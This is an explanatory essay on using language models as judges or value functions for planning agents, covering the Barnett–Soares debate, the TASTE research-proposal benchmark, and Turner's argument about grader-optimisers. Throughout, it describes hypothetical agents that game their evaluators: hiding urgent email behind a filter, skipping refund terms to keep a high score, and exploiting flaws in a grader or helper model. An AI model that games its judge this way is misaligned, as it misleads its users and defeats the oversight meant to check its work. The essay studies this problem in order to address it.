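Soares also doubted the value function itself, although he considered choosing the right objective less than a fifth of the whole problem. He gave the example of a woman in labour whose car has a flat tyre. A model that recommends calling an ambulance shows good sense, but no number of such answers would determine which futures a very powerful system should bring about.

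Barnett thought this understated the ability of GPT-4, which could discuss far subtler moral questions. He asked Soares to name something that people could do but models still couldn't do by 2028. Soares replied that ordinary people can't directly state a goal that would be safe for a superintelligence to optimise either. People who were careful enough might do it indirectly, by telling the system to pursue what humanity would want if people knew more and thought for longer. Yudkowsky calls his version of this *coherent extrapolated volition*. Soares predicted that a model trained only on text from before 1990 would not come up with the idea.

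He also warned against having a language model reflect on people's behalf, because small errors about how people reason could compound over a long chain of reasoning and lead to very different conclusions.

The disagreement arose partly because "human values" can mean either the answers people give when asked or the conclusions they would reach after long reflection, including about situations nobody has yet imagined. GPT-4 reproduces the answers fairly well. Researchers can't directly test whether a model gets the conclusions right, because nobody knows what they are.

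Barnett saw extrapolated volition as something to hope for, but thought a much lower standard would be enough to avoid a catastrophe. He pointed out that Yudkowsky himself had recommended starting with a *task AGI*, a powerful system limited to particular jobs. Such a system needs to distinguish acceptable ways of doing a job from unacceptable ones, but it doesn't need a complete theory of value. Bensinger also thought that developers would have to specify much less to make an AI accept correction than to make it pursue extrapolated volition, though still a lot.

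The everyday meaning is usually sufficient for the agents that book rooms and edit spreadsheets. A traveller who wants a refundable room would probably still want one after years of reflection. The everyday meaning would be less adequate for an agent told to "improve public health in this city", where the result depends on trade-offs between longevity, cost and personal freedom that residents have never settled.

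### Three meanings of "expressible"

A goal is *expressible* in words, in a weak sense, if someone can write it down. Both "write a coherent passage" and "do what is good for people" are expressible in this sense.

A stronger sense also requires the judge to rank ordinary outcomes as the user intends. Ordinary outcomes are the kinds that people commonly encounter or that a test would include. The judge can make occasional mistakes, as GPT-4 did when it voted on passages, as long as most of its rankings are right.

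The strongest sense covers every outcome the planner could bring about. If R is the set of those outcomes and U is their worth under the intended goal, the judge must satisfy

$$J(o_1, g) > J(o_2, g) \iff U(o_1) > U(o_2) \qquad \text{for all } o_1, o_2 \in R.$$

A planner can manage with slightly less than this. It carries out only the outcome with the highest score, so the judge can confuse two bad outcomes without doing any harm. What the planner needs is for the winner to be nearly as good as the best outcome available:

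$$U\big(\arg\max_{o \in R} J(o, g)\big) \;\ge\; \max_{o \in R} U(o) - \varepsilon.$$

Suppose a user asks an agent to "tidy the shared inbox so that nobody misses anything urgent". A current model would probably rank the ordinary outcomes correctly, such as an inbox sorted by deadline, one sorted by sender and one left in a mess. But the agent could also create a filter that marks every new message as not urgent. The inbox would look orderly, but people would miss urgent messages. A judge that reads about the filter may well reject it, but a more capable agent can try many other arrangements, some with faults that are harder to notice.

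The set R depends on the planner, so expressibility in the strongest sense does too. An agent limited to five clicks can reach few strange outcomes, so the same words and judge could be good enough for a weak planner but fail with a stronger one.

Barnett's evidence that GPT-4 answers moral questions well and follows instructions sensibly supports expressibility in the middle sense. The MIRI replies about the function itself concern the strongest sense. Soares recalled that Yudkowsky had long said the difficulty lay in cases that people can't easily approve or reject. An AI could construct an outcome that looks good to people but isn't, and so find out whether its objective is what they value or only what they approve of. Another participant noted that an AI with slightly wrong values might be safe as a chatbot but dangerous as a robot, because a robot has many more ways to exploit the difference.

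Good results on ordinary cases are weak evidence that a judge will be reliable in a search. If a judge makes no mistakes on 1,000 randomly chosen outcomes, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A search over 10,000 similar outcomes could then include about 30 that the judge gets wrong, and the search would tend to select any that the judge overrates. If the search reaches unfamiliar outcomes, the judge could get many more wrong.

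Still, a value function may not have to be perfect. Kwa and colleagues showed that stronger selection can keep finding better outcomes if large errors are rare enough. But a test of ordinary cases contains few of the highest-scoring outcomes, where such errors matter most.

### Omissions, vague words and a judge's own values

A judge scores a description of an outcome, and two different outcomes can have the same description. If d(o) is what the judge reads, then

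$$d(o_1) = d(o_2) \;\Rightarrow\; J(d(o_1), g) = J(d(o_2), g), \quad \text{even if } U(o_1) \neq U(o_2).$$

In the inbox example, a screenshot would look the same whether the agent had sorted the messages honestly or hidden the urgent ones with a filter. Suppose that one in ten inboxes that look like this has such a filter and is worth 0, while the rest are worth 1. The most accurate score for the screenshot is then 0.9, whether the inbox is good or bad. Random variation between runs can produce different scores, but it doesn't help tell the good inboxes from the bad ones. Even a judge with perfect moral understanding could not score the screenshot more accurately without seeing the filter settings.

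One of the MIRI documents that Barnett cited describes the ideal as a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its value. Planners give their judges far less, usually a paragraph or a few images. Barnett expected models that read images to help. Images would show the judge more of each outcome, but they also leave things out, as in Nguyen and colleagues' spreadsheet example.

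Vague words cause a different problem. "Somewhere quiet" could mean a room facing away from the street or a cottage an hour from the nearest town. When the planner compares the two, it books whichever better fits the judge's interpretation, and the user may never learn that there was a choice. Adding a sentence to the goal text narrows the range of possible meanings, but the judge has to interpret that sentence too.

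The judge's training could also affect how it scores particular goals. Developers train commercial models to avoid harm and to be balanced, honest and polite. Suppose a campaigner asks for the most one-sided leaflet possible. For this goal, leaflet A deserves 0.9 and the milder leaflet B deserves 0.7. If the judge's training leads it to take 0.3 off leaflet A for being one-sided, A scores 0.6 and the planner chooses B. This is an inference from how developers train models, and Gu, Koh, Nguyen and their colleagues didn't test it in their experiments with agents. A researcher could test it by having a judge score the same outcomes under two opposite goals and checking whether the ranking reverses.

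Such a bias would make the model less suitable for a planner that is supposed to accept any goal, the arrangement that resembles the orthogonality argument. It would help Barnett's proposal, though, because a human value function is supposed to prefer some outcomes to others whatever the user asks for.

### A test on research proposals

Barnett's comparison with human judgment covered everyday morality. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on a much harder task, telling good plans for AI safety research from worse ones. These plans have no answer key, so the researchers compared the models' choices with those of experienced people.

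Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions that might motivate a research project. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that researchers still held with strong confidence after discussion. Some early disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the text. The final benchmark has 92 pairs, and in each one a confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels 77% of the time.

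| Who chooses between the two proposals | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|
| Other researchers (estimate) | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5, maximum reasoning effort | 60% |
| Claude Fable 5, low reasoning effort | 48% |
| Weakest of the 19 models tested | about 41% |

The human figure is approximate. For many pairs, no second researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues combined scores from different people. On the 50 pairs that allowed a direct comparison, agreement was 83%.

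Fable 5's lead over the other models may be partly luck. If 19 models guessed independently, at least one would reach about 60% on 92 pairs roughly half the time. When Fable 5 scored proposals one at a time, more reasoning raised its accuracy from 46% to 58%. This suggests some real skill, although the test used the same pairs. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are much stronger than most models at practical agent tasks, scored near chance.

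Two kinds of error explain part of the gap. Reversing the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the motivating question, although the scoring guide they shared with the researchers said not to focus on this. When both proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations suggested that the quality of the answer had driven their choice in 42% of cases. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on these pairs by 17 points. The models therefore followed their own idea of a good proposal over a written instruction, although there were only 18 such pairs.

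Fable 5 did considerably better on the other 74 pairs, where the proposals answered different questions, agreeing with 69% of the labels. A planner normally compares several outcomes under one goal text, which looks more like the harder case. But the planner's user wants the outcome to fit the goal, so the habit that caused errors in this test would often be harmless in planning.

The benchmark also measures more than values, because a judge choosing between two research plans has to predict what each would discover and decide how much the discovery would matter. A wrong choice could come from either prediction error or judge error, and the labels don't distinguish the two. The researchers hardly agreed before discussion, so their first impressions would have been a poor standard for judging anyone's choices. The results therefore do little to challenge Barnett's claim about everyday moral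 judgment. They do count against extending it to complicated plans, and a powerful optimiser would produce many of those.

A reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. More time, access to other research, or feedback from experiments might help both. An agent that can run a small experiment first can correct a mistaken judgment before it commits to a plan, but it can't do this when even the first attempt at a step is irreversible.

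## The argument against agents that maximise a grader's score

Barnett's proposal did not specify how developers would get an agent to pursue the value function. A direct way would be to build an agent that aims to get high scores from it. In 2022, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that this would fail whatever the goal, because a capable agent with that aim would look for plans that mislead the judge. Turner calls the judge a *grader* and such an agent a *grader-optimiser*.

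### The diamond example

Turner, who wrote the first of his essays on the subject with Garrett Baker, imagines an AI whose designers want it to make a huge number of diamonds. An *actor* proposes plans, and a grader estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. The argument has five steps:

1. Suppose training succeeds, so that the actor wants what its designers trained it to want, namely plans that the grader rates as highly as possible.
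2. This actor wants high ratings, not diamonds. It will make diamonds only if that is the best way to get a high rating.
3. Any grader that people can build will overrate some plans, and the worst mistakes can give a useless plan a higher rating than any honest one.
4. The actor therefore has reason to look for the grader's mistakes, and a smarter actor will find more of them.
5. So the grader has to be right about every plan the actor can think of, which becomes harder as the actor becomes smarter.

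Capping the ratings would change the third step slightly. Some good plans would then get the top rating, but Turner expects that many bad ones would too.

He compares two ways of raising a boy who has been misbehaving at school. His mother could make him want whatever she would rate as working hard and behaving well, or she could make him want to work hard and behave well. The boy would study either way at first. But his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, which slightly raises her rating of any plan that involves the teacher. The boy who wants high ratings starts to work less and spend more time near the gym. If he became superintelligent, he might discover meaningless scribbles that would make her rate his plan at 10,000,000 instead of 8. The boy who wants to work hard would have no reason to use the scribbles.

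Turner's argument doesn't depend on the complexity of the goal, which was central to the dispute over Barnett's proposal. He thinks a superintelligent actor would exploit a grader for petting dogs or moving a single strawberry as readily as one for human values. If the task is to pick five flowers, the designers know what a flower is, but the actor is trying to get them to judge that it has picked five. He allows one exception, a grader that accepts only one exact sequence of actions. Such a grader leaves nothing to exploit, but its designers would have to know the sequence already.

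Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader secure against an actor of equal intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader was reasonably smarter than the actor. These are personal estimates that he did not test in an experiment.

### Which agents the argument covers

Many agents use a judge without being grader-optimisers. In December 2022, Turner added a definition under which a grader-optimiser is an actor that mainly or only optimises the grader's output. If Turner thinks of five things to do with his brother and chooses the one that sounds most fun, he is using a rating to have a good day. He would be a grader-optimiser if his only goal in life were to carry out the plan he would rate as most fun, and he would then gladly accept a plan that merely tricked him into expecting fun.

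The argument applies to agents that aim for high ratings from a grader, however developers trained them. Developers can use a grader to give rewards during training without producing such an agent. An agent that does aim for high ratings can exploit the grader without tampering with its code, by finding plans that the grader overrates even when it works as designed.

### An agent that values diamonds

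Turner's alternative is an agent that values diamonds themselves. He sketches a simple version in code. The agent starts with an empty plan, thinks of five possible changes, predicts their consequences and adopts one that leads to more diamonds. It repeats this until it finds no further improvement.

This agent also relies on an estimate that can be wrong, but it has a reason to avoid plans that exploit the errors. Suppose it considers searching through every plan it can imagine and taking the one with the highest estimate. It can predict that the search would turn up plans it overrates, and that acting on one would produce few diamonds. So it rejects the search and works on better ways to make diamonds. Vivek Hebbar similarly argued, in a comment on the essays, that an agent can use its evaluator to assess the plan "search widely and take the top result", and that the evaluator may give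 that plan a low rating.

A grader-optimiser has no such reason for caution, because a plan that fools the grader achieves its aim.

The agent that values diamonds can still make serious mistakes. The commenter tailcalled suggested that the hard-working boy might read about neurosurgery and ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him less distractible. Turner agreed that this could happen, but claimed that such an agent comes across its errors by accident, while a grader-optimiser looks for them.

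Turner suggests creating the agent by rewarding a pretrained model when it collects diamonds. He admits that this leaves open questions. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural", and argues that plausible ways of training an agent don't require it.

### When the instilled values are slightly wrong

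The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed that an agent with good values would avoid the problem, but asked how anyone would instil them. The mother might instead raise a boy who values challenging himself, takes ever harder courses and gets worse grades. If an AI's designers mistook pictures of diamonds for real ones during training and rewarded the plan that produced them, the AI could come to value the pictures. Or it could come to value pretty, transparent rocks, and eventually fill the universe with clear quartz.

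Such an agent would competently pursue the wrong thing and protect its wrong values from change, rather than fool itself. Shah therefore sees the same underlying problem in both designs, which is that powerful optimisation leads to bad results when its target is slightly off. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes similarly objected that Turner's agent seems free of conflict only if one forgets the programmer, whose idea of a diamond may differ from the agent's.

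Turner replied that values don't have to be exact. One student may care slightly more about grades and another about learning, and both will probably do well at school. Someone who loses one of the many habits that make up a liking for sweets still likes sweets. This reply is fair when an error only weakens a value or removes part of it, but it doesn't address Shah's quartz example, where the agent strongly values the wrong thing.

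Charles Foster, who largely sided with Turner, argued that an agent that wants diamonds will try to make them, whereas designers who make an agent want high ratings also need a grader that it can't exploit. Shah answered that designers must be able to evaluate plans accurately to instil the right values too, because otherwise they will reward the wrong plans in training. Designers who can do this already have a good grader.

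Foster thought the designers might be able to rely on understanding the agent's reasoning, even when its plans were too complicated to assess. Shah was willing to count that as accurate evaluation. By then they agreed on most of the substance. Foster still thought the agent with its own values was more promising on balance, while Shah was unsure which agent was better.

Turner's agent needs accurate evaluation during training, when the agent may still be weak and its plans simple, whereas a grader-optimiser needs it for as long as it operates. But people who don't yet know exactly what they want may prefer an agent that defers to a grader. Shah gave this as a reason for choosing grader-optimisers if he had to pick one of the two designs, and Foster acknowledged that changing the grader could change the agent's behaviour after training. The same flexibility makes a judge with a replaceable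 goal text attractive.

Turner summed up his disagreement with Shah as follows, including his guess at Shah's views:

| Task | Turner | Shah, as Turner understood him |
|---|---|---|
| Make an agent want high ratings | Very, very hard | Hard |
| Get good results from that agent | Extremely hard | Very hard |
| Make an agent hold a value of its own | Moderate to hard | Hard |
| Get good results from that agent | Hard | Hard |

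### Where the proposals come from

People usually compare a few plans rather than every plan they could imagine, so Turner expects their errors to be small. If he is grumpy while considering one of three research projects, he may wrongly reject it, but he doesn't expect the mistake to kill him.

Shah replied that choosing among two or three plans is not safe in itself. Random plans would be useless, so some process has already selected a capable agent's plans from a huge number of possibilities. Suppose a travel agent offers a customer only the three hotels that pay the highest commission. The customer can choose carefully among them and still get a poor deal.

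Shah considered several ways the proposals might be safe. They could resemble plans people have already tried, which would help for a while, but people will eventually want new plans. They could come from a safe subset, but someone would have to identify it. The agent could select them according to its values, but those values might be slightly wrong. Or they might not be strongly selected at all, in which case the agent is probably not very capable.

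But a narrow search can miss unusually good plans, so the computer scientist Wei Dai would like to get good enough at evaluating plans to search more widely.

The origin of proposals also matters to Turner's own argument. When Shah pointed out that the code for the diamond-valuing agent looked like an ordinary search for high estimates, Turner admitted that he was still somewhat confused about the exact boundary between the two designs, but answered that training shapes which plans an agent thinks of as well as how it rates them. A businessman and an animal-welfare activist, for example, think of different plans in the first place. Similarly, an agent that learned by getting diamonds would be much less likely to think of studying how a diamond grader works than one that learned by getting high outputs from the grader.

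Shah accepted that the proposals would differ but didn't think this settled the question. If safety depends on what an agent learned to propose, the comparison has to include how each agent was trained, but Turner mostly compares the finished designs.

### Graders that improve with the actor

Turner doubts that developers could prevent a clever actor from fooling a grader by continuing to improve the grader. Improvement might work because checking a plan is often easier than inventing one, but Turner argues that checking is no longer easy when the actor knows how the grader works and designs the plan to fool it.

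Shah thought that this pessimism came from imagining graders that see too little. Suppose an actor proposes to make a certain DNA sequence and release it into a pond. A grader that sees only the finished plan may be unable to tell what the sequence is for, but one that also sees the reasoning behind the plan could find out. A good grader would also reject any plan that made the actor much smarter without improving the grader to match, and approve plans for improving the grader.

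Foster pointed out that this only works if the grader gives some plan for improving itself a higher rating than it gives any plan that would fool it. Otherwise the actor will choose a plan that fools the grader.

In a related debate about AI systems that supervise a planning AI, Paul Christiano asked why only the planner's abilities should extend to problems much harder than those in training. If the planner can learn to devise plans for such problems, the supervisor might learn to evaluate those plans. One possible difference, based on Turner's argument, is that the planner needs to find only one serious mistake in the supervisor's judgement, while the supervisor has to avoid them all. This difference matters only if the planner is looking for mistakes, so Christiano's question is harder to answer when the planner is honest.

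Byrnes thought Turner was really objecting to simple graders that nobody updates and that are used to judge an enormous range of plans. After the two talked, Turner attributed their apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing.

### Scores for real and predicted outcomes

In his exchange with Shah, Foster distinguished between predicting what a plan would lead to and scoring that outcome, two jobs that a grader may do. In agent search, the world model predicts the outcome and the judge scores it.

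An agent could want a high score for the predicted outcome, J(ô, g), or for the outcome that really follows, J(o, g). The difference between the predicted score and the true worth of the real outcome is

$$J(\hat{o}, g) - U(o) \;=\; \big[\,J(\hat{o}, g) - J(o, g)\,\big] \;+\; \big[\,J(o, g) - U(o)\,\big].$$

The first bracket is how much higher the judge scores the prediction than the real outcome. The second is the judge's error about the real outcome. (The earlier formula measured prediction error in true worth, whereas this one measures it in the judge's scores, because those are what the agent wants.)

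An agent that maximises J(ô, g) benefits from errors in either bracketed term. It has no reason to correct an overly optimistic world model, because the optimism raises its score. Foster expected such an agent to study its predictor in order to exploit it.

An agent that wants a high J(o, g) gains nothing from errors in the first bracket. If it acts on an optimistic prediction, the real outcome will score lower than expected, so the agent has reason to make its predictions more accurate. But errors in the second bracket still raise J(o, g). Foster noted that this agent treats the scoring rule as correct by definition, so it has no other standard for judging a score mistaken.

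In the hotel example, suppose the world model omits room A's refund terms, but the judge would notice them on the real page. Room A scores 0.9 in the prediction and would score 0.1 in reality, while room B scores 0.8 in both. An agent that maximises the predicted score books room A. It has no reason to click on the refund terms first, since reading them could only lower the score. An agent that tries to maximise the real booking's score has a reason to click, and then books room B.

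Now suppose the prediction includes the terms, but the judge overlooks them there and on the real page. Room A scores 0.9 each time, so both agents book it.

| What the agent wants | Prediction omits the terms | Judge overlooks the terms |
|---|---|---|
| A high score for the predicted booking | Books room A | Books room A |
| A high score for the real booking | Checks the terms, books room B | Books room A |
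| The cheapest refundable room | Checks the terms, books room B | Reads the terms itself, books room B |

The agent in the bottom row is Turner's alternative. It does well because the example assumes that it has learned what "refundable" means. If its designers had accidentally taught it that any room with a cancellation page is refundable, it would book room A too, which is Shah's objection.

More accurate predictions could even make the judge's errors more harmful. An agent that can predict exactly how the judge will rate real pages can find more bookings that the judge will overrate, such as rooms at hotels that hide the terms in small print. Foster would no longer call an agent a grader-optimiser if it aimed for high scores on real outcomes rather than on the plan itself, but the name makes little difference to a user whose judge is wrong about the real outcome. When Nguyen and colleagues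 replaced predictions with real screenshots, their judges still misjudged whether tasks were finished.

Even an agent that aims for real scores must rely on a prediction when it chooses an irreversible step, because the real outcome arrives only after it has acted. But it has a reason to gather more information first.

### Choosing the best of three proposals

A web agent built like WebDreamer might carry out the highest-scoring of three proposed actions. Its final choice resembles Turner's design because it depends only on J(ô, g). If a faulty prediction or judgment gives one proposal the highest score, the program picks it, and nothing in the code compares the score with what the user wanted. The program also has no reason to correct its world model, because it has no aims and only compares three numbers.

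No part of this agent both aims for a high score and can plan how to get one. The policy reads the user's request and the current page, and suggests actions that look useful for the request. It doesn't receive the scores or reason about how to raise them, so it would make the same suggestions on a given page if a different judge were going to score them. The program that selects for high scores can't invent a plan, and at any one step it can at most triple the chance of a particular misleading proposal. By the standard of Turner's example about his brother, this agent is not a grader-optimiser.

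Turner also objected to a design in which an agent searches all possible plans for the highest-scoring one. Such a search would find the judge's worst errors even if nothing in it was trying to deceive the judge. Three proposals are very far from searching every possible plan, although repeated choices over a long task bring them somewhat closer.

A developer could test whether a policy aims at the score by giving the judge a deliberate flaw, such as adding 0.3 to the score of any page with a gold banner. With the web agent described here, the search would choose pages with gold banners more often, but the policy would be no more likely than before to propose visiting them from any given page. A grader-optimiser that knew about the flaw would start looking for gold banners.

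Training the policy on the judge's score could remove this difference. The US standards agency NIST warns that developers who use reinforcement learning must design tasks carefully, because models can otherwise converge on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, considers *helper* models that assist in training or checking a main system. It argues that the main system is more likely to exploit a helper if it is trained on the helper's output or has become aware of its situation, and less likely to do so if its goal is largely independent of that output. The untrained policy in the web agent is close to the safer case, because the judge's scores never change it.

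A policy trained on a grader's score may not aim to maximise it. In Zhou's experiment, training on a judge's verdicts made wrong answers more convincing, but the model could have learned a persuasive style without aiming to deceive the judge. Turner argues that rewards shape an agent's habits without necessarily becoming its goal. He and Shah both expected training with graders to produce mostly agents with goals of their own, not agents that maximise the grader's score.

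While the judge stays the same, a policy that exploits it out of habit and a grader-optimiser that exploits it deliberately can produce the same result for the user. Their behaviour should differ once the developer replaces the judge. The policy with only a habit would keep producing the old kind of persuasive answer until further training changed it, and the new judge might catch those answers. A grader-optimiser that learned of the change would start looking for the new judge's mistakes.
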